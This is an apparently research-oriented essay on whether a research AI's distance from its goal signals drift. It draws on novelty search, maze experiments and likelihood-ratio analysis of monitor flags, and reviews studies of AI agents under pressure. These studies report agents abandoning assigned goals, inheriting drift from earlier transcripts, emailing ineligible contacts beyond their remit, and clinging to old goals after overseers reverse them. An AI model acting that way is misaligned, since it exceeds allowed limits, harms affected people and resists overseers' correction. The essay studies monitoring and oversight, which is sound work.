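Kumar and colleagues focused on the internal structure of the two Skull networks. Every function in a CPPN produces a value at each point of the picture, so one can display its output as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate functions correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the Skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a weight just distorts the picture. A butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder showed the same contrast.

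They attribute the difference to the order of discovery. The Skull's lineage acquired symmetry by chance between generations 20 and 36, and then a face-like arrangement, well before any image resembled a skull. Later images inherited both. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favored representing the symmetry once and reusing it.

This supports Woolley and Stanley's view that the route affects the quality of the result, even if they were wrong about what a search guided by similarity can reach. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Kumar and colleagues examined only three pictures in detail and say nobody yet understands how much of the difference comes from NEAT, which starts with small networks and enlarges them gradually. They suspect the lack of a fixed target mattered more, because the runs in the 2011 experiment also used NEAT and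 still produced bloated networks.

The difference matters in practice when someone wants to change the picture. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained both kinds of network on one part of an image, first towards a variation and then back to the original. They then measured how much this damaged the rest of the image. The evolved networks forgot substantially less than the gradient-trained copies, provided the variation suited how they were organised. A training method that copied the evolved organisation into fresh networks also reduced forgetting, so a network can get at least some of the benefit without going through the original lineage.

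A laboratory should probably care how the system arrived at a battery material if it wants to adapt the result to the next material, but it might not if it only wants the one.

### What counts as looking unrelated

The Skull's ancestors look unrelated to it when one compares the pictures, but less so when one compares the networks, because the later ancestors already had the symmetry that the Skull would use. How unrelated two artifacts appear therefore depends partly on their representation, the form in which they are described for comparison.

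Two images can differ in every pixel and still be one small change apart in the network that generates them. For example, the target could be a strip of four pixels, 0110, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The strip 0100 differs from the target in one pixel and 1001 differs in all four, so a search that selects by pixel difference would keep 0100 and discard 1001. But 1001 is symmetrical, like the target, and a network that computes brightness from the distance to the centre could turn it into 0110 by reversing the sign of a single weight.

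In other experiments in the same thesis, Gaier predicted how well untested control networks would perform by comparing networks by the genes they shared through descent. In a task where the network has to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, these predictions roughly halved the number of trials that NEAT typically needed. However, they estimated a network's current performance, not what its descendants could do, which is what matters for a stepping stone. Gaier also left open whether the method would work on CPPNs.

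The right representation is much easier to pick once the result is known. Symmetry seems like the property to check for because the Skull turned out to need it. But the Butterfly is symmetrical too, so an overseer who had noticed symmetry at generation 36 would have had no particular reason to expect a skull.

The battery laboratory is in a slightly better position because it knows where its graphs came from. Its monitor checks only the text of the notes, but the laboratory could check the structure of the graphs instead, to see whether those of real crystals still belong to the class that the theorems cover. If they do, the theorems apply to the movement of ions, however little the notes mention it. If the system has moved on to a class that includes no crystal's graph, the theorems no longer apply. A chemist and a mathematician could probably check this in an afternoon, though even theorems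 that apply may not help anyone build a battery.

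## When does ignoring the goal help a search, and when does it fail?

The Picbreeder experiments both gave the search a target and removed the people who had been choosing. A maze allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can remove the goal from the selection rule, leave the rest of the program unchanged, and count how often a robot gets out.

### A maze with its exit behind a wall

Suppose the exit lies 10 metres straight ahead of a robot, just behind a wall, and the only way round starts with a corridor that leads backwards. A robot that drives at the wall stops 1 metre from the exit, while one that gets halfway down the corridor stops 14 metres away. A search that keeps whichever robot finishes closest will discard the second, even though only the second has started on a route out. Small changes to the first robot only move its stopping point along the wall. This makes distance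 from the exit a deceptive objective in this maze.

Lehman and Stanley built two mazes on this principle for *Abandoning Objectives*. A small neural network steers the robot without a map, using six sensors that measure the distance to nearby walls and four that show the rough direction of the exit. NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, evolves the network. In the medium maze, a robot that gets partway along a winding path can score higher than one at a dead end. In the hard maze, the search has to go through areas with much lower scores to reach the exit.

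### How novelty search works

Novelty search replaces the distance score with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is. In the maze, "behaviour" means only the point where the robot ends up. The search repeats five steps:

1. Run each new robot and record where it finishes.
2. Find the k nearest finishing points among the current population and the archive, and take the average distance to them. This average is the robot's novelty score.
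3. If the score is above a threshold, add the robot to the archive permanently.
4. Breed the next robots from those with the highest novelty scores.
5. Stop if a robot has finished close enough to the exit.

In symbols, the novelty of a robot x is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15, but this example uses k = 3. If the three nearest earlier robots finished 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the robot at the wall, its novelty is 0.2. If the three nearest to the robot in the corridor finished 3, 4 and 5 metres away, its novelty is 4, so the search breeds from that robot. The archive stops the search from repeatedly returning to the same places, because a place that many robots have reached no longer scores highly.

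Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run. As a control, they ran NEAT with parents picked at random. They later removed two outer walls from the hard maze and ran the two main methods 100 times each.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
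| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, the goal-directed search always succeeded, but it took about three times as many evaluations as the search that ignored the goal (an average of 56,334 against 18,274). On the hard maze, it did no better than random selection, so distance from the exit was practically useless as a guide.

Novelty search also did well on a walking task, where a simulated two-legged robot had to travel as far as it could in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, its robots walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots from a search that rewarded distance travelled. The distance score favours robots that fall forwards a long way, which is a poor start for learning to walk.

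### Room to wander

With two outer walls removed from the maze, novelty search almost always failed, and its small lead over the goal-directed search was not statistically significant. A robot could now leave the maze and earn a high novelty score by stopping at new places in the empty space outside, without getting better at steering. In the closed maze, most new places lie beyond some obstacle, so a robot has to steer better to reach them.

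How well novelty search works depends on how behaviours are described as well as how many are possible. Lehman and Stanley also described each robot in the closed maze by 200 points along its path, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, and novelty search performed about as well as before. It still worked, though about three times more slowly, when they recorded only which of 16 squares the robot finished in. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, and rewarded unusual distances, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, a robot in a dead end counts as identical to one on the right path if both are equally far from the exit.

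Lehman and Stanley found another limit in a companion experiment, where they generated 360 random mazes and evolved small steering programs for each. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than goal-directed or random search, but all three did worse as the shortest route grew longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with routes over 80 steps. Even when novelty search is more likely than the other methods to reach a distant goal, it may still be unlikely to succeed.

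It is also slightly misleading to say that novelty search ignores the goal. The selection rule doesn't use the goal, but researchers' concerns enter the search when they choose how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley recorded where robots finished because the goal was to reach an exit. If they had recorded which way the robots faced, a robot could have scored well by turning on the spot. Meyerson and Miikkulainen point out in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (2017) that researchers usually choose a description that matches either the task or what they find interesting.

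This matters for drift because systems differ in how much novelty they can find. If the battery laboratory rewarded new combinations of conductivity, voltage and stability, the system would still produce things a chemist cares about, and physics would limit how many it could find. Like the robot outside the maze, a system that earns credit for new theorems about graphs has no such limit, because it can always alter a definition slightly and prove something new. Lehman and Stanley describe a mild version of this even in the closed maze, where the search can continue after a robot has reached the exit, producing robots that stop in slightly different spots. They accept that this would underwhelm a human observer.

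### Bringing the goal back in

Meyerson and Miikkulainen argue that novelty search loses focus in large behaviour spaces and spends most of its effort in regions that lead nowhere. Their remedy keeps a score for performance but limits which candidates can displace each other. For candidates x and y with scores f(x) and f(y), whose behaviours are a distance d apart, they calculate:

e(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) − d

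One candidate outranks another if its lead in score is at least as large as the distance between their behaviours. Suppose x scores 10 and y scores 7. If their behaviours are 2 apart, x outranks y. If they are 5 apart, x does not outrank y. A weaker candidate can therefore survive if it is different enough. An algorithm built on this rule outperformed earlier combinations of novelty and performance on test problems that contained useful stepping stones.

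In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) pose a more direct challenge. They dropped the novelty score altogether and split the objective into parts. One of their problems was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. A tour that visits 63 squares scores almost perfectly but may be very unlike any complete tour. They divided the board into regions and counted the squares visited in each one. To pick each parent, their program put the regions in a random order, kept only the candidates that did best on the first region, then the best of those on the second, and so on. A candidate with a poor total can be picked if its strong region comes up early.

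With 16 or 64 parts, this method found longer tours than MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind. It also solved a deceptive maze faster than MAP-Elites, while the version with an undivided objective failed to solve it. Lehman and Stanley had objected that people can't design a series of easier objectives without already knowing the stepping stones. Boldi and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because cutting a maze into squares doesn't require knowing the route. Cutting each run into equal periods of time worked about as well on the deceptive maze.

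Splitting the goal into separate measures protects partial progress, which a single score often misses. It would do less for the graph theorem, which would score zero on every measure if the laboratory divided "better battery materials" into conductivity, voltage, stability and cost.

All these methods still need someone to choose the parts or describe the behaviour. Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, had a neural network learn the description from records of what simulated robots did. On two mazes and two locomotion tasks, their method beat every conventional optimiser they tried, and it roughly matched the best method with hand-made descriptions or beat it by up to 34%. So a search may not need an expert to say which differences matter. But they trained the network to place robots with similar scores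 close together, so the objective still shaped the description.

### A few human choices

People can also give the search direction while it runs. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, showed users the paths of a dozen robots and asked them to pick promising ones. Users could then breed from these directly, start a short novelty search from them, or switch to an ordinary search for the exit. Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times.

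On the hard maze, runs in which users guided the search needed 7,481 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone. Users made about 32 choices per run, or one for about every 230 robots, and asked for novelty search in 59% of those choices. The whole process took less than seven minutes.

The users had the advantage of seeing the maze from above. To test how much this explained, Woolley and Stanley ran an automatic search that rewarded robots for passing a series of points along the correct route. It needed 26,954 evaluations, so knowing the route accounts for only a small part of the gain. They suggest that people also notice things like needless loops in a robot's path, which are hard to put into a formula. They didn't test human selection without novelty search, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

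The small number of choices is encouraging for an overseer. But the users could easily see that a robot was stuck in a corner, whereas a chemist looking at 12 graph theorems may have no idea which are promising.

### When a language model proposes the changes

The evolutionary searches in these experiments all made new candidates by randomly changing or recombining old ones. Research agents use language models, which propose changes meant as improvements, and the evidence that wandering helps looks weaker there. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on improving solutions to eight tasks, including route planning, packing and finding equations that fit data. Every run used the same program to select candidates by score, and the researchers measured how far each new candidate was from all earlier ones.

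Average novelty didn't predict how well a run ended. The best runs made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of possible solutions, while weaker models kept drifting between distant regions. But novelty made an improvement more likely when the current candidates were already close together, though not when they were widely scattered.

This evidence points the other way from the maze results, though it doesn't overturn them. Each task had a reliable score and, unlike the hard maze, none was designed to be deceptive. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also well behind current ones. Within those limits, the study suggests that when a language model works on a problem with a good score, wide wandering is more often a sign of a poor search than of a productive one.

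Filtering ideas for novelty can still help a search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce unwanted behaviour in other models. In one variant, an agent could test only proposals that an AI judge found surprising enough, but the agent's objective stayed the same. The filtered search did better than the unfiltered one at reducing sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and equally well at reducing power seeking. Two behaviours are limited evidence, but they show that researchers can require unfamiliar ideas in a search without abandoning its goal.

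The choice of search space may matter more than whether a search follows or ignores its goal. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate systems that evolve programs with much simpler methods on the same budget. In every setting, at least one simple method did as well or better. Changing the search space improved the results of both the simple and the elaborate systems. The battery system changed its search space when it began to describe crystals as graphs, but its similarity score fell that week.

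### When to expect irrelevant-looking steps

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) prove in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* that keeping low-scoring solutions as stepping stones can be necessary in practice. In one of their problems, the search must choose a limited number of items, such as sites for sensors, and each extra item adds less than the one before. A good set of three sensors may score worse than a mediocre set of ten, but it is a natural start for a good set of four. MAP-Elites, which here keeps the best set of each size, is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value in a reasonable expected time. An otherwise identical search that always discards the lowest scorer can take exponentially long to reach about 50%.

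The proof and the experiments together suggest that a search is likely to pass through irrelevant-looking states under these conditions:

- **The score leads to a dead end.** On the hard maze, every route to the exit went through worse scores. Where steady improvement leads all the way to the goal, a search has little reason to leave that path.
- **The search moves in small steps.** A method that can change many things together may get past a dead end directly, as gradient descent did with the Skull.
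- **Nobody knows the route.** Once people can mark points along it, they can give credit for each one, and the steps no longer look irrelevant.
- **The measure misses what early and late results share.** A small set of well-placed sensors looks poor by total value and good for its size.

The battery laboratory can check the first condition by looking at its screening results. If screening known compounds was still turning up better conductors when the system abandoned it, the laboratory has less reason to think that progress required a detour. If the results had not improved for weeks, a change of direction was more likely to be needed, though not necessarily this one.

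## Does the argument rule out distance as a sign of drift?

Suppose the battery laboratory's screening had stalled and the project needed a detour. The similarity monitor would still have flagged the graph work in week three. Whether the laboratory could safely ignore that flag depends on a step in the stepping-stone argument that the picture and maze experiments didn't test.

### The argument in steps

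Stanley and Lehman's (2015) book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which opens with the chapter *Questioning Objectives*, is the fullest popular statement of the argument. In one of its examples, the first computers ran on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were working on electricity and radio. FoAM's collection of extracts from the book, also titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, includes the claim that a distant objective is "the ultimate false compass".

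Applied to monitoring, the argument runs:

1. People usually reach ambitious results through stepping stones that do not resemble those results.
2. A search that always picks whatever looks closest to its goal will therefore discard stepping stones it needs.
3. So a system on a productive detour will often be far from its goal.
4. Therefore, a large distance from the goal is no evidence that a system is drifting.

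Steps 1 to 3 fit together reasonably well, at least for searches whose score leads to a dead end. Step 4 doesn't follow from them, because step 3 describes only productive systems, while step 4 compares them with drifting ones. To reach step 4, the argument also needs the premise that productive systems are far from their goals about as often as drifting systems are.

Doctors face a similar problem with coughs. Most people with a cough don't have pneumonia, and prescribing antibiotics for every cough would do a lot of harm. But a cough still makes pneumonia somewhat more likely, because people with pneumonia cough more often than people without it.

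Distance to the exit of a maze can be useful information even when always moving closer to the exit is a bad rule. A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* mentions A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining and extends the route with the lowest total. It keeps the other routes in reserve, so it can use closeness to the goal and still back out of a dead end near the exit. However, A* needs a suitable estimate of the remaining distance, which nobody has for battery research.

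### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 research systems are running, with 100 drifting and 900 on productive detours. In reality, some would be plainly on topic, and others would be on detours that are not drift but lead nowhere. The monitor flags 90% of the drifting systems, or 90 of them. If it also flags 80% of the productive detours, it raises 720 false alarms, and only 90 of the 810 flagged systems are drifting. A flag raises the probability of drift from 10% to about 11%. If the monitor flags only 20% of the detours, it raises 180 false alarms, and a flag raises the probability to 90 in 270, or about 33%.

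The likelihood ratio is the flag rate for drifting systems divided by the flag rate for productive detours. With the first rate fixed at 90%, everything depends on the second:

| Productive detours flagged | Likelihood ratio | Probability of drift after a flag | Probability of drift without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 11% | 5% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 33% | 1% |
| 5% | 18 | 67% | 1% |

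The top row, where the two rates are equal, is the only one in which distance is useless as a sign of drift. In the 80% row, a flag is only weak evidence of drift, but the absence of a flag still halves the probability of drift. The strength of the stepping-stone argument as an objection to monitoring is therefore an empirical question that depends on how often productive detours are flagged.

The 90% is also an assumption. For example, a similarity monitor would miss a system that had drifted into trivial variants of one battery compound. If enough drift took this form, productive detours could be flagged more often than drifting systems, and a flag would be slight evidence against drift.

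If the system is still working on the same graph problem a week later, a second flag mostly repeats the evidence from the first. If the two flags were independent, the likelihood ratio of 4.5 would apply twice and raise the probability of drift to 69%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how well the monitor is designed. The first version of the coding monitor in *Nautilus Compass* ranked a deviating prompt above an acceptable one about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Rewriting its reference texts to look like tasks instead of general maxims raised this to 79%. A better embedding model and ten examples of difficult false alarms accounted for most of the further rise to 92%. In a simulation described in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor whose baseline used the wrong sample size had a false-positive rate of about 90%, which would put it in the top row of the table. Neither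 project tested productive detours in research, so these results show only that design can greatly change the rate.

### Successes that looked irrelevant

Most of the book's evidence comes from tracing successes backwards. Stanley's slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, pair some of the site's top images, such as a teapot, a penguin and a lamp, with ancestors that look nothing like them. In a 2015 article from UCF, his university, he says that almost all the interesting discoveries came from people who weren't looking for them.

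This shows that most good images had ancestors that looked unrelated, but not how often images with no good descendants looked equally unrelated. Presumably nearly all of them did, since very few pictures of any kind resemble a teapot. If so, distance from the teapot would have been almost useless for telling its ancestors from dead ends, which helps the argument. But it gives no reason to think that an odd-looking picture is promising. In his slides, Stanley calls the space of possible images desolate and notes that almost every random picture looks like the same few blurs.

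Judging from successes alone is survivorship bias. Suppose a funder supports 1,000 lines of research, of which 900 look irrelevant to the goal and 100 look relevant. Eighteen of the irrelevant-looking lines succeed, as do 6 of the relevant-looking ones. A historian who studies the 24 successes will correctly find that three-quarters looked irrelevant. Yet 98% of the irrelevant-looking lines failed, and the relevant-looking ones were three times as likely to succeed.

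Medicine has a well-known dispute about how much basic research contributes to clinical advances. In the 1970s, Comroe and Dripps traced the research behind major clinical advances and judged that about 40% of the essential papers were not clinically oriented. According to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, Grant and colleagues later tried to repeat the exercise with a revised method, put the share of basic research at between 2% and 21%, and called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". So it is hard to estimate even the share of successes that once looked irrelevant, and finding the share of failures that once looked irrelevant would take a different study.

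The high failure rate of irrelevant-looking work also isn't enough to make distance a sign of drift, because most relevant-looking work fails too. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes 101 papers from leading basic-science journals that clearly promised a major clinical application. About two decades later, 27 of the technologies had reached a randomised trial, five were in licensed use and one was in wide use. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval for human applications*, half of 281 therapies had not entered any human study at least ten years after their first animal study. An overseer therefore needs to know whether irrelevant-looking work fails more often than the rest.

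### Following research forwards

Sampat and Yaqub, who study research funding, treat serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact". One way to test it is to take a large set of grants, regardless of their outcomes, and see which ones people later used.

Li, Azoulay and Sampat did this in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* for 365,380 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), almost all those it awarded from 1980 to 2007. Private-sector patents later cited research from 31% of them. The rate was 35% for grants whose abstracts mentioned a disease and 30% for the others. If we count a grant that mentions no disease as looking irrelevant, apparent irrelevance was a very weak sign that nobody would use the work. The two groups were about the same size, so these figures imply that roughly 52% of the unused grants looked irrelevant, compared with 46% of the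 used ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, almost the same as in the second row of the table.

This is better evidence for the stepping-stone argument than stories about vacuum tubes. However, the grants had all passed expert review, which probably removed many pointless proposals before the comparison began. The problems an AI system picks for itself have not been through such a review. A grant whose research goes unused is also a poor measure of drift, since an honest study of a disease can fail. Li and colleagues caution that patent applicants may cite papers for legal reasons rather than because they relied on them.

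In *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues measured something closer to goal distance. They trained a classifier to sort papers into the NIH's research categories, then compared each paper's categories with those of the grant that funded it, for about 1.25 million pairs. Seventy per cent of the papers had at least one category that the grant lacked (58% after the researchers merged similar categories), but only 13% had no category in common with the grant (11% after merging).

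So a monitor that flagged any new topic would flag most ordinary medical papers, while one that flagged only a complete change of topic would flag about one in eight. If the stricter monitor caught 90% of drifting systems, a flag would raise the probability of drift from 10% to 43%. The monitor would probably catch fewer than 90%, because a drifting system may keep some connection with its original topic.

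Highly cited papers strayed from their grant's topic about as often as the rest. Restricting the sample to the top 10%, 5% or 1% changed the results by 1.4% at most, so straying was not a sign of how important the work was. Papers that appeared longer after the grant began were also slightly more likely to include an unexpected category. Some growth in distance is therefore normal, and a fixed threshold may flag sound projects more often as they get older.

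These changes of topic seem to be real rather than errors by the classifier. Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, which draws on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, concludes that changes between grant and publication are common and often come from serendipity, failure or curiosity. But Aslan and colleagues had to leave out grants that produced no usable publications, so their sample excludes many of the lines of work that failed.

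In a fair test of AI research systems, evaluators would choose the lines of work before anyone knew how they would turn out, and would keep the abandoned ones in the sample. They would measure distance at the same stages for each, and people who hadn't seen the scores would later judge which had drifted. The scores would also have to have no effect on funding during the study, because a project that loses its computing budget after being flagged will look like a failure whatever its merits. The grant studies meet only some of these conditions, and they followed human scientists rather than AI systems.

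### Distance from what?

The argument is strongest against treating distance from the initial goal as a sign of drift. Stanley's favourite example is a picture of a car that he bred on Picbreeder. He started with an alien face and wanted to breed more of them, but the eyes moved down and became wheels. A monitor that compared his work with his original aim would have flagged the car, his best discovery, as drift.

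The argument gives much less reason to expect a large distance between successive steps. Each stepping stone has to be within reach of the one before, and the car grew out of the alien through small changes. If a research system jumps to a new subject with no recorded connection to its earlier work, the book's examples don't justify the jump. Small steps are weaker evidence against drift than large jumps are for it, because small steps can add up. In the battery case, the biggest change came in week two, when the graphs still plainly represented ions. In a passage that FoAM reproduces, Stanley and Lehman recommend comparing where a search is now with where it has been, but they treat a large difference as a good sign.

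An overseer could also measure distance from the nearest thing people care about. If C is a list of human concerns and d(x, c) is the distance between the current work x and one of them, the measure is:

D(x) = the smallest value of d(x, c) for any c in C

Many of the book's examples would score well on this measure. Vacuum tubes had no visible connection with computing, but *Review Essay* notes that early radio receivers used them to detect signals. The magnetron, which led to the microwave oven, was already powering radar. In Picbreeder, someone liked each of the Skull's ancestors enough to pick it. These stepping stones were close to something people already valued, even though they were far from what they led to. The flatworm is an exception because it lived before there were people to value it.

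The list is hard to write. In the three-number embeddings from the earlier battery example, an open question in pure graph theory might have the vector (0, 0, 1). The system's week-four work has a similarity of 0.92 to that question and only 0.23 to the question about batteries, so whether the work has drifted depends on whether the laboratory, or anyone else the system is meant to serve, has reason to care about graph theory. Almost nothing will be far from a list that includes everything anybody finds interesting, but if the list includes only the laboratory's stated aims, the measure is little different from distance from the initial goal. Nobody can list in advance the concerns that people will have only after a discovery makes them possible.

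### How the defenders reply

Stanley and Lehman limit their claim to ambitious objectives. Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, quotes them as saying that objectives are fine when "sufficiently modest", and takes their advice to apply when the goal is not already "within sight". They would presumably accept a distance threshold on the screening of known compounds.

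The moon landings look like a counterexample, because they were ambitious and people achieved them by aiming at them. *Review Essay* replies that NASA could break much of the task down into engineering problems. Nobody could have done that in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. On this reading, an objective is ambitious when people can't see the steps that lead to it, so the same goal can become less ambitious as knowledge grows. That restriction seems sensible, but it is hard to apply halfway through a project, because the battery laboratory doesn't know how many steps remain or whether the next one involves work on graphs.

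Stanley and Lehman propose following what is interesting, not wandering at random, and they treat novelty as a rough shortcut for finding it. They would therefore replace the distance score with another form of guidance, such as the human choices in Picbreeder. Their book gives little support to a system without any guidance.

Stanley does object to monitoring itself. In Farnam Street's interview *Kenneth Stanley*, he calls assessment and metrics "just a security blanket" and says that people have to tolerate some failures so that stepping stones can multiply. The book also cites Campbell's law, that the more a measure influences decisions, the more people will distort it. The book's example is a bounty on dead snakes in India under British rule, which led people to breed cobras for the money.

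This is a good reason not to tie a computing budget to a similarity score, but the score may still be informative as long as no rewards or penalties depend on it. How many failures an overseer should tolerate depends on how bad the failures are and how valuable the successes are.

### What an overseer can still do with distance

Suppose that stopping a drifting system saves an amount S, while stopping a productive one loses an amount L. If p is the probability of drift, stopping pays on average only when:

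p × S > (1 − p) × L

S has to be more than twice L at a 33% probability of drift, and more than eight times L at 11%. A productive detour could easily be worth more than a few weeks of computing, so a distance flag alone will rarely justify stopping open-ended research.

A review is easier to justify. If a chemist and a mathematician can check the graph work in an afternoon, a one-in-three chance of catching drift is probably worth their time. If the monitor flags 80% of productive detours, they will spend eight afternoons on sound projects for each one they spend on a drifting project. That might still be acceptable for an expensive system if the reviewers can tell sound projects from drifting ones.

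*Recursive Governance* separates these decisions. A score up to one and a half times the threshold puts an agent under review, and a higher score takes it offline until it passes a full validation. In the simulation, this rule distinguished sound agents from those with injected drift, but the sound agents had kept to behaviour like that seen during validation. A productive detour may go much further from the goal, so in research a very large distance should probably lead to a review rather than a shutdown.

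Wang and colleagues also use low similarity to prompt a review, but they want a second alarm for the opposite problem, when an agent's queries become too alike or it finds too much evidence that agrees with its hypotheses. The agent must then try new vocabulary, look for evidence against its views and consider analogies from other fields. This may well take it further from the original question, which is another reason not to penalise distance automatically.

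Distance also has more modest uses. A laboratory with many systems can use it to decide which to review first, and a reviewer can use the distance between successive steps to find where the subject changed in a long log. In the battery project, the flag came in week three, but the reviewer should start with the notes from week two, when the system first turned the crystals into graphs and may have written down why.

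## What drift has been seen in AI agents and discovery systems?

The calculations about flags assumed that one research system in ten is drifting and that a monitor catches 90% of those, but nobody has measured either figure. Most recorded drift consists of agents failing to follow a fixed instruction. AI systems that do research also go wrong often, but usually by badly answering a question they were given. There is very little direct evidence of a research agenda slowly losing touch with what people care about.

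### Trading under pressure

The trading simulation that Arike and colleagues built is one of the tests least like open-ended research. An agent manages a portfolio with one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. Each available stock suits only one of these goals, so the agent can't serve both. As it trades, it receives emails and news articles with arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch.

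The drift score compares two runs. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

Arike and colleagues tested four models, with 20 runs per condition. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding a few sentences telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case. Capability alone did not prevent drift, since the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both scored above 0.9 when the prompt simply stated the profit goal.

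Another version of the test is closer to the battery case. The agent first had to pursue the other goal for a while, as a means to its real one, and then switch back. All four models drifted more when they had spent longer on the other goal, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely did. It never bought the wrong stocks more than in its undisturbed runs, even after spending more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the other goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading periods.

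Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift because the original instruction lies far back in their context. When they replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When the filler was instead repeated examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift rose again. They conclude that agents tend to continue whatever pattern appears in their own history, though they call this evidence only suggestive. If the same holds in research, several weeks of graph proofs would make further graph proofs more likely, whether or not they were still useful.

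### Drift that passes from one agent to another

Arike and colleagues advised against using their test on later models because it was already too easy for the best model they tested. Menon and colleagues confirmed this with newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now some way behind the best. Under the original kind of pressure, all of these newer models had drift scores of practically zero over 30 steps.

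They then gave these models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly carried on in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the transcript included a long detour and a failed switch back, only GPT-5.1 did.

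This matters for research systems that run for months, because they build on notes that earlier agents wrote. Upgrading the model halfway through wouldn't necessarily correct the drift. But the size of the effect depends on the setting, and in a simulated emergency room, most of the same models recovered fully after taking over from an agent that had drifted.

The emergency room example also shows how narrow this definition of drift is. The agents were instructed to put insured patients first, then pressured to put the sickest first. An agent that gave in would be scored as drifting, although most people would say it was now pursuing a more worthwhile goal. Both teams measure whether agents follow an instruction. Following it may also serve people well, but the scores don't measure that.

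An agent can also be too persistent. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in an agent's instructions halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Such an agent would appear free of drift, and the problem would show only when someone had a good reason to change the question.

### Looking further without acting on it

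An agent can search outside its remit without acting on what it finds. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, measured searching and acting separately in a simulated Hong Kong asset management firm. The agent had to email a quarterly update to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. A manager then kept asking it to reach more people, but never told it to ignore the rules. Voroshilov counts a search for ineligible contacts as query drift and an email to them as action drift.

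| Agent's instructions | Messages from the manager | Runs with query drift | Runs with action drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say who is eligible | 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Say who is eligible | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Describe the job only vaguely | 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

(The paper's abstract gives the figure for six messages as two, but its results section gives four.) With the vague instructions, the agent contacted up to 220 people when only 14 were eligible. So writing the limits down made the largest difference.

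A monitor that checked only the queries would have flagged all 15 runs in the first row, including the 13 in which the agent emailed nobody outside its remit. Among those runs, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help predict which agents will act. It does separate them from the ten runs without pressure, in which the agent never widened its search. Query drift therefore seems to be a good sign of pressure pushing an agent off course, but it doesn't reliably show whether the agent will act on it.

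Similarity thresholds for research agents also apply to queries, where the problem is probably worse because research involves reading widely. If the battery system looks up a few papers on graph theory, it uses almost no computing. The laboratory should worry more about the weeks of computing that follow.

### Losing the goal and losing what it refers to

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can drift from its goal. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the agent later works with. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent has lost track of which things the goal refers to.

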